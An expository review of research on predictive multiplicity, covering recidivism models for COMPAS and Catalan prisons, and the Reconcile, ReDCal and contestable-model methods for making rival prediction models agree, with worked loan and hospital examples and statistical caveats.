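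The conflict ratio is the share of good models that make the less common prediction for a person. It is 0.1 if 90 of 100 models predict "yes" and 10 predict "no", and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models split evenly. Ambiguity does not distinguish between these cases, so the conflict ratio is more informative for deciding which people's cases a human should review.

Frohnapfel and colleagues checked the sampling method against TreeFARMS, which can list every good sparse tree. They used 6,907 COMPAS records with 12 yes/no features and a tolerance of 0.05, measured on accuracy minus a penalty for each leaf. TreeFARMS found more than two million good trees, with an ambiguity of 52 percent on held-out cases. A sample of 500 trees reached 48 percent. Samples also had lower ambiguity than the full set on the two other datasets, as expected, because adding a model can raise ambiguity but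 never lower it.

A further experiment suggests why this sample did so much better than the 1,100 logistic regressions. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the points lay in a region where the two outcomes were evenly mixed, so good models should split evenly over those points. They first trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the settings, and the trees mostly agreed even in the mixed region. When they trained each tree on 800 cases drawn at random from the 8,000, 200 trees were enough to come close to an even split. The 1,100 logistic regressions had also all used the same training cases. The comparison is not exact, because the tree experiment also had a tolerance five times as large, which makes conflicting models easier to find.

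### A lower figure from Catalonia

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less conflict when they studied a system in daily use. Prisons in Catalonia have used the system, RisCanvi, since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending to prison records, which gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases. They trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

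Their class consists of scoring systems that assign whole-number points to 43 features. Points cannot be negative, so a worse record never lowers the score. They ran a solver ten times to find accurate scoring systems, then searched near each result for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. At a tolerance of 0.01, this produced a pool of 78 models. Two models picked at random agreed on 91 percent of the test cases, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. The points for each feature varied widely between models, even though their predictions were mostly the same. Disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

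Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest agreement the models could have had. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The error rates fix the total number of errors, and disagreement is greatest when those errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. With 78 models that are each wrong 35 percent of the time, roughly the test error of the scoring systems from the first search, two randomly chosen models could agree on as few as 54 percent of cases. The actual models agreed far more often because they mostly made their errors on the same people.

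| | Marx and colleagues | Frohnapfel and colleagues | Singh and Castillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | COMPAS, 5,380 people | COMPAS, 6,907 people | Catalan prisons, 1,881 test cases |
| Class | Linear classifiers | Sparse decision trees | Scoring systems without negative points |
| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Models examined | Search of the whole class | Over 2 million, the full set | Pool of 78 |
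| People with conflicting predictions | 44% | 52% | About 30% |
| Conflict between two models | 17% at most | Not given | 9% on average |

The lower figures for Catalonia do not prove that predictions for prisoners there depend less on the choice of model. The 78 models are only part of the Rashomon set, and the search was designed to find models with equal error rates, not models that disagree. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may also have excluded models that would have disagreed. They note that finding out whether any good model would change a given prisoner's prediction requires a separate search for that prisoner, as in the third step of the COMPAS measurement. Their figures are better evidence of the conflicting predictions an institution would face if it built its models this way.

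For the remaining conflicts, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. This rule was 71 percent accurate on the test cases, compared with 65 percent for the scoring systems from the first search. Most released prisoners do not return, so a rule can easily gain accuracy by predicting "no" more often. The lowest-score rule also missed 31 percent of those who did return, compared with 17 percent for the earlier systems. The average of the accuracy rates for prisoners who returned and those who did not barely changed, at about 70 percent. Each prisoner's score still comes from a scoring system in the class, but the rule that takes the lowest of 78 scores is not in the class. An institution may therefore settle conflicts with a rule outside its chosen class, even if it wants to stay within that class.

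### Reconcile on 4,517 pairs of models

Behzad and colleagues carried out the first experiments with Reconcile. Their five datasets were COMPAS, the Adult data on income, records of 1,000 German borrowers, crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and answers to the American Community Survey. From the survey they took three tasks: predicting income, a recent change of address and a long commute. They built pairs of models in three ways:

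- two types of model trained on the same data, such as a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases;
- one type of model trained on two separate sets of cases;
- one type of model trained on two separate sets of features.

The base models were decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, and linear or logistic regressions. A pair of models qualified if their Brier scores were within 0.05 of each other and their predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5 percent of cases. Behzad and colleagues used the same values in Reconcile, setting ε to 0.2 and α to 0.05. They trained the models on 60 percent of each dataset, ran Reconcile on another 20 percent, and tested the results on the rest. They repeated each experiment 100 times and obtained 4,517 runs.

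Reconcile stopped after one to seven rounds in every run. The theorem's limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds, averaging about 2,800. The limits assume that every patch lowers the mean squared error by only the guaranteed minimum, 0.000125 at these settings. A patch that moves a tenth of the population by 0.2 towards the right average lowers it by 0.004, or 32 times as much.

In nearly all runs, no test cases remained in the disagreement region, although the algorithm may stop as soon as the region contains less than 5 percent of cases. Accuracy also improved, with the lowest, median and highest Brier scores across runs falling for each dataset. Behzad and colleagues describe models with an empty disagreement region as agreeing completely, but an empty region only means that no two predictions for the same case differ by more than 0.2. Two such models could still lead to opposite decisions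 about an applicant near a lender's cut-off.

Some pairs also included poor models. At these settings the theorem's limit equals the sum of the two Brier scores multiplied by 8,000. For a limit of 5,256, the scores summed to 0.657, so at least one model scored about 0.33 or worse, well above the 0.25 for predicting 0.5 for everybody. The average limit corresponds to a better score of about 0.18 per model. But the rule for admitting a pair compared the models only with each other, not with the best model in a class, so some pairs would not belong to any reasonable Rashomon set.

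The COMPAS measurements found conflict between rival members of one class with the same training cases and features, but the experiments started from models with separate features or separate training cases. Models with separate features are an especially easy case for Reconcile because each has information that the other lacks, like the splits on a and b in the loan example. Models trained on separate cases differ partly by chance, and more data would bring many of them closer together without any patches.

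All the data were tabular. Behzad and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because Reconcile uses only the models' predictions and would work the same way for images or text. The guarantees hold for any type of data, but the number of rounds and the gain in accuracy depend on how the models err, and simple models of tabular data may err differently from large neural networks.

The theorem offers little assurance at these sample sizes. For ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the formula requires 200,000 fresh cases, before constants and logarithmic factors. Reconcile had about 200 cases in the German data and about 20,000 in the largest survey task. A disagreement region with 5 percent of the German cases contains ten people, and a default rate measured on ten people can have a standard error of 16 percentage points. The evidence that the corrections carry over to new people therefore comes from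 the test cases, and it is stronger for the survey and the Adult data than for the German borrowers.

Behzad and colleagues also adapted Reconcile to estimates of treatment effects, where two methods may disagree about how much a treatment helps a particular group. Because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, their version compares each estimate with the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people. They tried it on data about infant deaths among twins, where the treatment was being the heavier twin, and on an American high-school trial of a programme meant to change how students think about learning. The procedure stopped within 18 rounds and removed the disagreement in nearly all cases. These runs used estimates for only 468 groups of twins and 173 groups of students and allowed disagreement on 1 percent of them, so in the school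 data a patch could be based on a single group.

### Combining a whole pool

Reconcile takes two models at a time, but an analyst may have a dozen. Behzad and colleagues propose reconciling two models chosen at random, keeping one of the results, reconciling it with the next model, and continuing until none remain. They tested this on pools of up to 12 models, including random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, which all had an accuracy between 65 and 70 percent in cross-validation. They compared it with taking a majority vote, picking a random model for each person, and picking one random model for everybody. For the crime rates, which are not yes/no outcomes, they averaged the models' predictions instead of taking a vote.

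The table gives the mean squared error of sequential Reconcile minus that of each alternative. A negative number means that Reconcile did better.

| Alternative | Difference in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.032 | −0.038 to −0.027 |
| Random model for each person | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| One random model for everybody | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.005 |
| Average of the models (crime rates only) | +0.130 | 0.126 to 0.135 |

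Behzad and colleagues tried sequential Reconcile on only one dataset, a set of crime data, where it did better than voting and random choice but worse than plain averaging. The size of the gap with averaging is uncertain because the interval they report is too narrow for the accompanying test statistic, though both indicate that averaging did better. Behzad and colleagues suggest that Reconcile did worse because a patch can push a prediction past its correct value. Another possible cause is that only about 400 communities were available for estimating all the patches.

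Reconcile's win over majority voting should be discounted somewhat, because it would have an advantage even without correcting any errors. It returns probabilities, while a vote returns 0 or 1, and the Brier score penalises such extreme predictions heavily when outcomes are uncertain. For someone whose true risk is 0.7, predicting 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, while predicting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. The experiments did not include the average of the models' predicted probabilities, which would be a fairer comparison for the yes/no tasks.

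We can use the midpoint identity to roughly estimate how well averaging might have done. For more than two models, the Brier score of their average is lower than the mean of their Brier scores by the variance of their predictions for the same person, averaged over people. Picking a random model for each person achieves that mean score, provided the model returns a probability. Sequential Reconcile improved on random choice by 0.012. Averaging, which needs no additional data, would have gained as much if the models' predictions for a typical person had a standard deviation of 0.11.

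Averaging also leaves the class, because the average of a tree, a regression and a nearest-neighbour model is none of the three. The crime-rate result is therefore evidence against only one way of leaving the class.

Reconcile has a clearer advantage when some of the models are bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in each pool with random predictors, one at a time. Two or three random predictors ruined the majority vote, while sequential Reconcile, which checks each disagreement against outcomes, stayed more accurate until every model had been replaced. In a similar experiment, one of two models guessed at random for a racial minority. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as the other one.

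Behzad and colleagues also prove a lemma about this robustness, which limits both final Brier scores to at most 4ε + 3α above the better of the two models' guaranteed scores. At their settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this margin is 0.95. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful, and the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

An analyst may instead want to keep a pool of models but reduce the disagreement among them. Behzad and colleagues measured this disagreement by adapting ambiguity to probabilities, taking the gap between the highest and lowest prediction for each person and averaging it over people. Reconciling every possible pair and keeping all the resulting models reduced the average gap by 0.046. Reconciling the models in sequence and keeping one from each step reduced it by 0.202.

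The sequence did better even though it requires far fewer runs. Reconciling all pairs does not make the whole pool agree, because models corrected against different partners can still differ from each other. It also produces a larger pool, and the range of predictions tends to widen with more models. Neither pool was the full Rashomon set of a single class.

### The order of the corrections

The result of sequential reconciliation depends on the order of the models. On the Adult data, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. The difference of 0.009 is three quarters of reconciliation's average advantage over picking a model at random. On COMPAS, changing the order moved both ambiguity and discrepancy by more than 0.1 in some cases.

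The order in which models are reconciled matters because each patch changes the next disagreement region and so determines which corrections are available later. The best order gives the largest total gain across all patches, but the analyst cannot know these gains without running the algorithm. Twelve models can be ordered in more than 200 million ways, even if swapping the first two makes no difference.

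Two lenders with the same models and data can therefore reconcile the models correctly but in different orders, and give an applicant different probabilities. They could agree on an order in advance, or try several and keep the one that gives the lowest error on new cases. If several orders did almost equally well, the lenders would again have to choose among nearly equally accurate models.

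## What agreement between models does and does not settle

Two lenders who use the same data and agree on the order of corrections can get their models to make nearly the same predictions for almost every applicant, but those predictions can still be wrong. The lenders can also reach opposite decisions when a predicted risk is close to their cut-off. A few applicants remain in dispute, and a third lender may later introduce another model. Roth and colleagues raise most of these difficulties and offer replies.

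### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues guarantee that models will agree, but not that they will be correct, and explain the difference with two imaginary worlds. A forecaster knows only the date and must predict whether it will rain. In one world, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked a random half of all days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. In both worlds it rains on about half the days, with no pattern, so the forecaster cannot use past weather to determine which world it is. Yet the true probability of rain differs between the two worlds by one half every day.

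A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 in either world. In the second, someone who knew God's list would score 0. If anyone's forecasts of new days reliably scored below 0.25, the first forecaster would have to admit that 0.5 was wrong. Until then, nothing in the data counts against it. Testing one forecaster alone is not enough to show knowledge of the true probabilities. Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Alvaro Sandroni that if a test is certain to pass a forecaster who knows those probabilities, an algorithm without that knowledge can pass it too, whatever the outcomes.

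They reply that every correction lowers the Brier score and so brings a model closer to the truth on average, although the corrections stop once the available models agree. They also regard agreement among people who accept the same data as a limited form of objectivity.

In the loan example, both models are still wrong about groups 00 and 11 when the corrections stop. The original models already agreed on those groups, and comparing two models cannot reveal an error they share. Shared errors are common when models learn from similar data.

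An ordinary calibration check would find the error in group 00, because the reconciled models predict 0.35 only for this group, where 20 percent default. The original split on a would have passed the check, because it predicted 0.35 for groups 00 and 01 together, and their average default rate is 0.35. Correcting group 01 therefore made the error in group 00 easier to find, but Reconcile doesn't test for it.

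### From probabilities to decisions

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5. A decision turns out wrong if the lender accepts someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid.

| Group | True probability of default | Split on a | Split on b | Chance that the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 | Accept | Accept | 0.2 |
| 01 | 0.5 | Accept | Refuse | 0.5 either way |
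| 10 | 0.5 | Refuse | Accept | 0.5 either way |
| 11 | 0.8 | Refuse | Refuse | 0.2 |

The original models lead to opposite decisions for half the population, yet both have an error rate of 0.35. No classifier that uses a and b can have a lower error rate, because the best decision is clear for groups 00 and 11, and either decision is equally good for the other two. A model outside the class can therefore beat both original models on the Brier score but not on the error rate, so leaving the class cannot break the tie in error rate. Roth and colleagues' explanation that multiplicity comes from restricting the class therefore fails for yes/no decisions, even when the tie is exact.

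Reconciliation moves the predictions for groups 01 and 10 to exactly 0.5, the cut-off, so a tiny difference in the estimate can change the decision. An estimate from 100 past applicants could easily be 0.47 or 0.53. Two lenders with separate samples would therefore make opposite decisions about group 10 roughly half the time. More data would bring their estimates closer together, but they would disagree just as often, because each estimate would still be about as likely to fall above the cut-off as below it.

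These conflicts do the lender little harm. Making the worse decision about someone with a true risk of 0.52 raises the chance of an error from 0.48 to 0.52. But the decision can matter a great deal to the applicant, because it determines whether they get the loan.

Models that agree can also lead to a bad decision. If a default costs the lender three times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds one quarter. The two original models and the two reconciled ones all predict a risk of at least 0.35 for everybody, so a lender using any of them would refuse every applicant. Lending to group 00, whose true risk is 0.2, would have been profitable.

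In real data, too, models can still disagree about decisions after they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues found that Reconcile removed gaps above 0.2 in nearly all their runs. But in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reconciled a best-scoring model with a randomly chosen model that scored nearly as well, and the two still gave opposite decisions for about 4 to 16 percent of people, depending on the dataset.

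### Reconciling actions

Ally Yalei Du, Daniel Ngo and Zhiwei Steven Wu show in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that reconciliation can even make decisions worse. Their example has two equally common types of patient. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

| Type | True probability of illness | First model | Second model | First model after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
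| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first model's predictions are 0.2 lower than the second's for everyone, so the disagreement region is the whole population. Half of all patients are ill, which matches the second model's average prediction but not the first model's average of 0.3. Reconcile therefore adds 0.2 to the first model's predictions. Its Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36, and the two models now agree exactly. But a hospital that treats anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5 now makes the wrong decision for every patient, whereas it made the right decision for type 1 when it used the first model's original predictions.

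The example is extreme, because predicting 0.5 for every patient would have beaten both models. But it shows how a patch can improve a group's average while moving some people's predictions to the wrong side of the cut-off.

One possible remedy is decision calibration, which Du, Ngo and Wu take from earlier work. For each action, it compares the average prediction with the average outcome among the people for whom the model recommends that action. If the two match, the institution can correctly estimate its losses from following the model. But two models can both pass this test and still conflict, as the one-split loan models do. Under either split, 35 percent of accepted applicants and 65 percent of refused applicants default, exactly as predicted.

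Du, Ngo and Wu therefore combine the two methods in an algorithm called ReDCal. The analyst supplies two models, the possible actions and one or more loss functions, which measure how bad each action is under each outcome. A person is disputed if the models recommend different actions and, under at least one model, the expected losses of those actions differ by more than a chosen margin. The algorithm then repeats these steps.

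1. Find the loss function and the pair of conflicting actions that put the most people in dispute. If those people make up less than a chosen share of the population, stop.
2. Among them, compare how much the two actions actually differed in cost with the difference each model predicted. Select the model that was further off.
3. Shift that model's predictions for these people by its average error.
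4. Check the corrected model's decision calibration within the same group, and correct it further until it passes.

In the hospital example, with a margin of 0.1, the models disagree only about type 1 patients. None of these patients are ill, so ReDCal selects the second model and lowers its prediction for them from 0.6 to 0. The hospital now makes the right decision about type 1 under both models, but it still wrongly leaves type 2 patients untreated because the models agree that they need no treatment.

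Let μ be the margin, ν the permitted share and d the number of possible outcomes. By the main theorem, ReDCal stops after at most 4d(B₁ + B₂)/(μ²ν) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' original Brier scores, summed over all outcomes. Each round lowers the Brier score of the model it changes. The expected loss from following either model can rise only slightly, and the analyst can limit the rise in advance by making step 4 stricter. When ReDCal stops, less than a share ν of the population remains in dispute for each loss function and each pair of conflicting actions. With fresh data, similar guarantees hold for new cases, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions and loss functions.

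Because of the margin, the guarantee does not cover near-ties. If the final models predicted 0.48 and 0.52 for groups 01 and 10, the two actions would differ in expected cost by only 0.04, so at a margin of 0.1 ReDCal would not count these applicants as disputed. Switching models could still reverse the lender's decisions about half the population. Without a margin, the algorithm would have to keep correcting differences too small to measure with any realistic amount of data.

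The methods in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* work directly on yes/no predictions. They start with the pairs of models that disagree most and weigh accuracy against agreement. For groups 01 and 10, the held-out cases gave no reason to prefer either decision. A method that also rewards agreement can still pick one without losing accuracy, but the choice would only be consistent, not better supported by the evidence.

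Du, Ngo and Wu tested ReDCal on two image collections. For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they used two existing neural networks and randomly generated losses for ten actions. For HAM10000, a set of photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, they trained two networks to about 88 percent accuracy. The actions were to treat or not to treat, and the losses were based on medical knowledge plus random noise. On held-out images from both collections, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did, and Reconcile sometimes increased it. Reconcile improved the Brier score more. An institution that knows the losses from its decisions therefore has reason to prefer ReDCal, but because the losses in these tests were so random, the results give little indication of how large the benefit would be in a real hospital.

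### The few who remain in dispute

Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point for 99 percent of people, and an institution uses one of them to make an important decision about Kasey, who is in the other 1 percent. The models' agreement about other people does not help Kasey. Roth and colleagues, who adapted this objection from a question by Konstantin Genin, concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability.

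They reply that few people are in Kasey's position, so the institution can treat these cases differently. It could send them to a panel of experts. If Kasey clearly prefers one outcome, it could use the prediction more favourable to him. More data can also shrink the disputed share, but the number of cases needed rises steeply. By the formula for Reconcile, cutting the share from 5 percent to 1 percent takes about 125 times as many.

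The guarantee that disputes are rare applies to the population the data came from. Roth and colleagues note that if the sample misrepresents the people the institution serves, the models may disagree about many more of them. Even with a representative sample, the people they disagree about may mostly belong to one group. If the models disagree about 1 percent of the population, those people could be half of a minority that makes up 2 percent.

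Expert review helps most when the experts can learn something missing from the record, such as a new job offer. Otherwise their predictions are subject to the same uncertainty as the models' predictions, and the experts may add their own biases. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. An expert can also work with a model to settle a case. Eaton and colleagues point to research on short exchanges between two models, or between a model and a person, that produce a single prediction or action more accurate than either could have reached alone.

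Singh and Castillo test the benefit of the doubt on a large scale by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of 78 models. They defend this rule by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour before release, which they take as an admission that doubt is unavoidable. Prisoners usually cannot see how the score works, so they cannot show that an equally good model would have given them a lower one. The rule automatically gives them the lower score they would have won in a successful appeal.

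For the 2019 releases, the rule wrongly classed 28 percent of the prisoners who did not return as likely to return, compared with 43 percent for the scoring systems from the first search. The rule missed more of those who did return than the scoring systems did, but far fewer than the system now in use, which misses 84 percent. Averaged across the two outcomes, the rule was more accurate than combining the models, picking one at random or taking the highest score.

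Some of this success may not carry over to other settings. The training data included people released in the most recent years only if they had already returned to prison, which may have made the models overestimate risk. In that case, taking the lowest score would partly correct that bias. The models also had not been reconciled, and they disagreed about roughly 30 percent of prisoners, so the rule affected many more people than Roth and colleagues have in mind.

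The benefit of the doubt extends to more people as the pool of models grows, because an added model can lower someone's lowest score but never raise it. It also works poorly when the institution is distributing something scarce. If the models disagree about which patients belong in the top 100, a hospital with 100 nurse visits cannot give one to every patient whom some model places there. But accepting all the loan applicants in groups 01 and 10 leaves the error rate at 0.35, so a lender who cares only about that rate loses nothing by giving them the benefit of the doubt.

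### Challenges from later models

After two models are reconciled, a third can still disagree with the result. The institution could run Reconcile again each time someone proposed a new model, but the simplest way to do this would need fresh data every time. To use less data, Roth and colleagues propose a "contestable model", which consists of the current model and one fixed set of held-out cases. Anyone can challenge the model by submitting a rule that picks out a group, such as "applicants who answer no to both questions".

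1. The institution takes each held-out case in the group and subtracts the prediction from the outcome. It adds up the differences and divides by the total number of held-out cases. The result equals the group's share of the population multiplied by the model's average error in the group.
2. It ignores the sign, adds a little random noise and compares the result with a threshold T, which also contains noise.
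3. If the result is below the threshold, the institution rejects the challenge and leaves the model alone.
4. Otherwise it accepts the challenge, estimates the average error in the group, again with some noise, and patches the model's predictions there.
5. After a fixed number of accepted challenges, the held-out cases retire and the process stops.

A challenge therefore succeeds only if the group's share of the population, multiplied by the model's average error on that group, is at least T. If T is 0.02 and we ignore noise, an average error of 0.2 in a tenth of the population is just enough, and so is an average error of 0.05 in two fifths. A challenge on behalf of a group with less than 2 percent of the population cannot succeed, however wrong the model is about that group. In the loan example, a challenge on behalf of group 00 would score 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and succeed, which would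 correct one of the errors that the reconciled models share.

The number of successful challenges is limited. A patch on a group with share g and average error Δ lowers the Brier score by gΔ². Because g is at most 1, this reduction is at least (gΔ)², and so at least T². With T = 0.02, at most 0.25/0.0004 = 625 challenges to a model with a Brier score of 0.25 can succeed, no matter who brings them.

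Unsuccessful challenges have no such limit, which creates a statistical risk. A challenger could submit many random groups, note those for which the model's predictions happened to look slightly wrong in the held-out cases, and combine them into one group for which the predictions looked badly wrong. The model would then be "corrected" for a chance pattern. The noise prevents this by hiding the influence of any single held-out case on the answers. Researchers first developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect personal data. Later theorems showed that an analysis with this property that is accurate on a sample is also accurate for the population.

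The necessary noise depends mostly on the number of accepted challenges, which is limited. The number of attempts matters only through its logarithm. Leaving out constants and the permitted probability of failure, n held-out cases can serve K challenges if the threshold is about

T = (log K / n)^(1/3).

Solving for K gives exp(nT³), so at a fixed threshold, the number of challenges a dataset can support grows exponentially with the number of cases. At a threshold of 0.02, a million cases would support about 3,000 challenges, and two million would support about nine million. Smaller datasets require a much higher threshold. With 10,000 cases and 1,000 challenges, the threshold is about 0.09, so the challenge for group 00 would fail. Lowering it to 0.0375 for the same number of challenges would take about 130,000 cases.

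Two contestable models can also reconcile through challenges. While they disagree by more than ε on at least a share α of the population, each model faces a challenge on each half of the disagreement region. Roth and colleagues show that at least one challenge succeeds if the number of held-out cases is on the order of log K/(α³ε⁶), again leaving out the probability of failure. With α and ε both at 0.1, that is a billion cases before logarithms and constants. Their proof requires more cases than necessary. On the larger half of the region, some challenge must score at least (α/2) × (ε/2) = αε/4. Using this as the threshold changes ε⁶ to ε³ and reduces the billion to a million, before multiplying by a constant of 64.

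Every accepted challenge changes predictions. Engineers call frequent changes of this kind churn, and Eaton and colleagues note that needless churn can disrupt systems built around an earlier model. A contestable model limits churn because it changes only when there is good evidence that the change improves accuracy. But the order of the challenges can still affect the final model, as it does for Reconcile.

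"Contestable" can also mean something closer to what Kasey wants. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses a person's ability to make a case for overturning an algorithmic decision, and points out that an error may originate outside the model. If a clerk records the wrong answer to question b and so moves an applicant from group 10 to group 11, even a model that predicts the true probability for every group will put the applicant's risk at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Correcting the record would fix this error, but a challenge on behalf of a large group would not.

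## What is lost when a model leaves its class, and ways to recover it

Roth and colleagues show that a model produced by Reconcile consists of two original models and an ordered list of patches, which together determine every later prediction. A lender who uses such a model may lose a property that the hypothesis class guaranteed, such as a rule short enough to read. The lender can try to recover readability by turning the corrected predictions back into a readable model, or can avoid patches by announcing a wider class at the start.

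### The parts of a patched model

In the loan example, with a permitted gap of 0.1, the list has four patches.

1. Where the first model is higher by more than 0.1, subtract 0.15 from the first model.
2. Where the second model is higher by more than 0.1, add 0.15 to the first model.
3. Where the first model is higher by more than 0.1, add 0.15 to the second model.
4. Where the second model is higher by more than 0.1, subtract 0.15 from the second model.

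For an applicant from group 10, the original models predict 0.65 and 0.35. Patch 1 lowers the first prediction to 0.50, and patch 2 does not apply. The first prediction is still 0.15 higher than the second, so patch 3 raises the second to 0.50. The two predictions are therefore equal by patch 4.

None of the patches refers to a or b. Whether a patch applies depends only on the gap between the two models' current predictions, so the lender must keep running the second model even if it uses only the first model's predictions. Here, such a lender could delete patches 3 and 4, because they come after the last change to the first model. It would have to keep earlier changes to the second model, since they affect who receives the later patches.

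The list itself takes up almost no space. With Behzad and colleagues' settings, each patch fits into about one byte, and no run needed more than seven patches. The second model is a larger burden, because the lender has to store, run and maintain it. Retraining either model changes the gaps, and the old patches then apply to different people, so the lender has to reconcile the models again.

These drawbacks grow with the number of models. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that sequential reconciliation takes more computation than simpler ways of combining a pool of models. Reconciling twelve models in sequence takes eleven runs, and the final model may depend on all twelve originals. With up to seven patches per run, the list of patches could reach 77.

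### Properties that a patch can break

For decision trees, the rule's growth is limited because the reconciled model, like the average of two trees, fits into a single tree of at most twice the depth. A person's two original predictions depend only on which leaf the person reaches in each tree, and so do all the later gaps and patches. The reconciled model therefore makes one prediction for each pair of leaves. Two trees of depth three, with up to eight leaves each, combine into a tree of depth at most six with up to 64 leaves. Further patches change the predictions in those leaves without adding more leaves.

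Reconciling a pair of depth-three trees thus produces a model in a different class, the trees of depth six. The best depth-six tree is at least as accurate as any such pair, but finding it is much harder than making a few patches. Twelve depth-three trees could produce 8¹², or about 69 billion, combinations of leaves, though most would contain no applicants.

Sparsity can be lost too, because the reconciled model may need every feature that either original used. Behzad and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of features, so neither model used the other's features until the two were reconciled. Reconciling linear models also makes their predictions less smooth. The difference between two linear models is linear, so the first disagreement region has a straight border, and the patched predictions jump at that border. Two applicants with almost the same income could then receive predicted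 risks that differ by 0.15.

A patch can also break monotonicity, the requirement that a prediction never move in the wrong direction as a feature rises. A lender might require, for example, that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise. In this invented example, the three groups are equally large, the permitted gap is again 0.1, and rounding is ignored.

| Missed payments | True probability of default | First model | Second model | Both models after Reconcile |
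|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both original models meet the requirement, and so do the true probabilities. The models disagree only about applicants with one missed payment, so Reconcile corrects the predictions for that group and stops. The Brier scores fall from 0.197 and 0.174 to 0.167, but an applicant with a clean record could now lower their predicted risk by missing a payment. This happens because both models' predictions are 0.2 too high for applicants with no missed payments, and Reconcile leaves them unchanged because the models agree. Averaging the two original models would have kept the requirement, since the average of two rising functions also rises, but its Brier score would have been worse, at 0.184.

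A computer could still check such requirements for a reconciled pair of small trees by examining the combined tree, but checking every combination of leaves for twelve trees is impractical. The patch formula can also produce predictions outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, adding 0.1 to a prediction of 0.95 gives 1.05. Cutting the prediction off at 1 fixes this and reduces its squared error, since every outcome is 0 or 1.

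### Reconciling a Rashomon set

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026, Parian Haghighat, Hadis Anahideh and Cynthia Rudin try to combine agreement among models with a readable model. They use three techniques to correct the models in the set, then propose training a single interpretable model on the result. Elsewhere, Rudin recommends choosing among the models as they are.

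**Outlier correction** changes the recorded outcomes of outliers, which are cases whose outcomes none of the good models can predict. Haghighat and colleagues rank the training cases by the distance between the recorded outcome and the average prediction of all the models, flip the outcomes of the top 2 percent, and retrain. In the validation set, which they hold back from training, they replace 1 or 3 percent of the outcomes with the models' average prediction.

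This makes sense if the surprising records are mistakes, but noisy outcomes can be surprising even when they are recorded correctly. In the loan example with 1,000 applicants, group 00 has 250 applicants and a true default risk of 0.2, so about 50 of them will default. Those defaults are among the outcomes furthest from the models' average prediction. If ten of the 20 flipped records were defaults from this group, its default rate would fall to 0.16, and the retrained models would underestimate its risk. Changing the validation set is also a problem, because some of the labels used to check which model is wrong would then come from the models' own predictions.

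**Local patching** corrects predictions one person at a time. For each new case, it finds the most similar validation cases and checks whether their outcomes fall mostly above or mostly below a model's predictions. If so, it shifts the model's predictions in that neighbourhood, provided the shift does not worsen the Brier score there. Reconcile corrects everyone in a disagreement region together and needs a second model to define that region.

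After tuning, Haghighat and colleagues used five neighbours and required at least 60 percent of the outcomes to fall on the same side of the prediction. This requirement excludes nothing when outcomes are yes/no and predictions are strictly between 0 and 1, because at least three of the five outcomes always fall on one side. A default rate measured on five people can also have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Haghighat and colleagues say that five neighbours are probably too few.

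**Pairwise reconciliation** is the closest of the three to Reconcile, but it works on a whole pool of models.

1. Average all the models' predictions for each validation case to get a consensus.
2. Select the pairs of models whose predictions differ most on average.
3. For each pair, split the disagreement region according to which model is higher and take the larger part. Skip the pair if that part has fewer than 15 cases.
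4. Select the model with the worse Brier score there. Find the shift that would match its average prediction to the average outcome, and the shift that would match it to the average consensus. Use the midpoint of the two shifts.
5. Keep the patch only if it lowers the model's Brier score on those cases by at least 0.0001. Then apply the same shift to new cases where this pair disagrees in the same direction.

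The procedure repeats until no patch passes the test, all the models nearly agree, or it reaches a limit on rounds. Reconcile would instead shift the model all the way to the observed average and choose the correction that most improves the Brier score. Its theorem guarantees near-agreement when Reconcile stops, but does not cover this procedure, which can stop because no patch passes the test.

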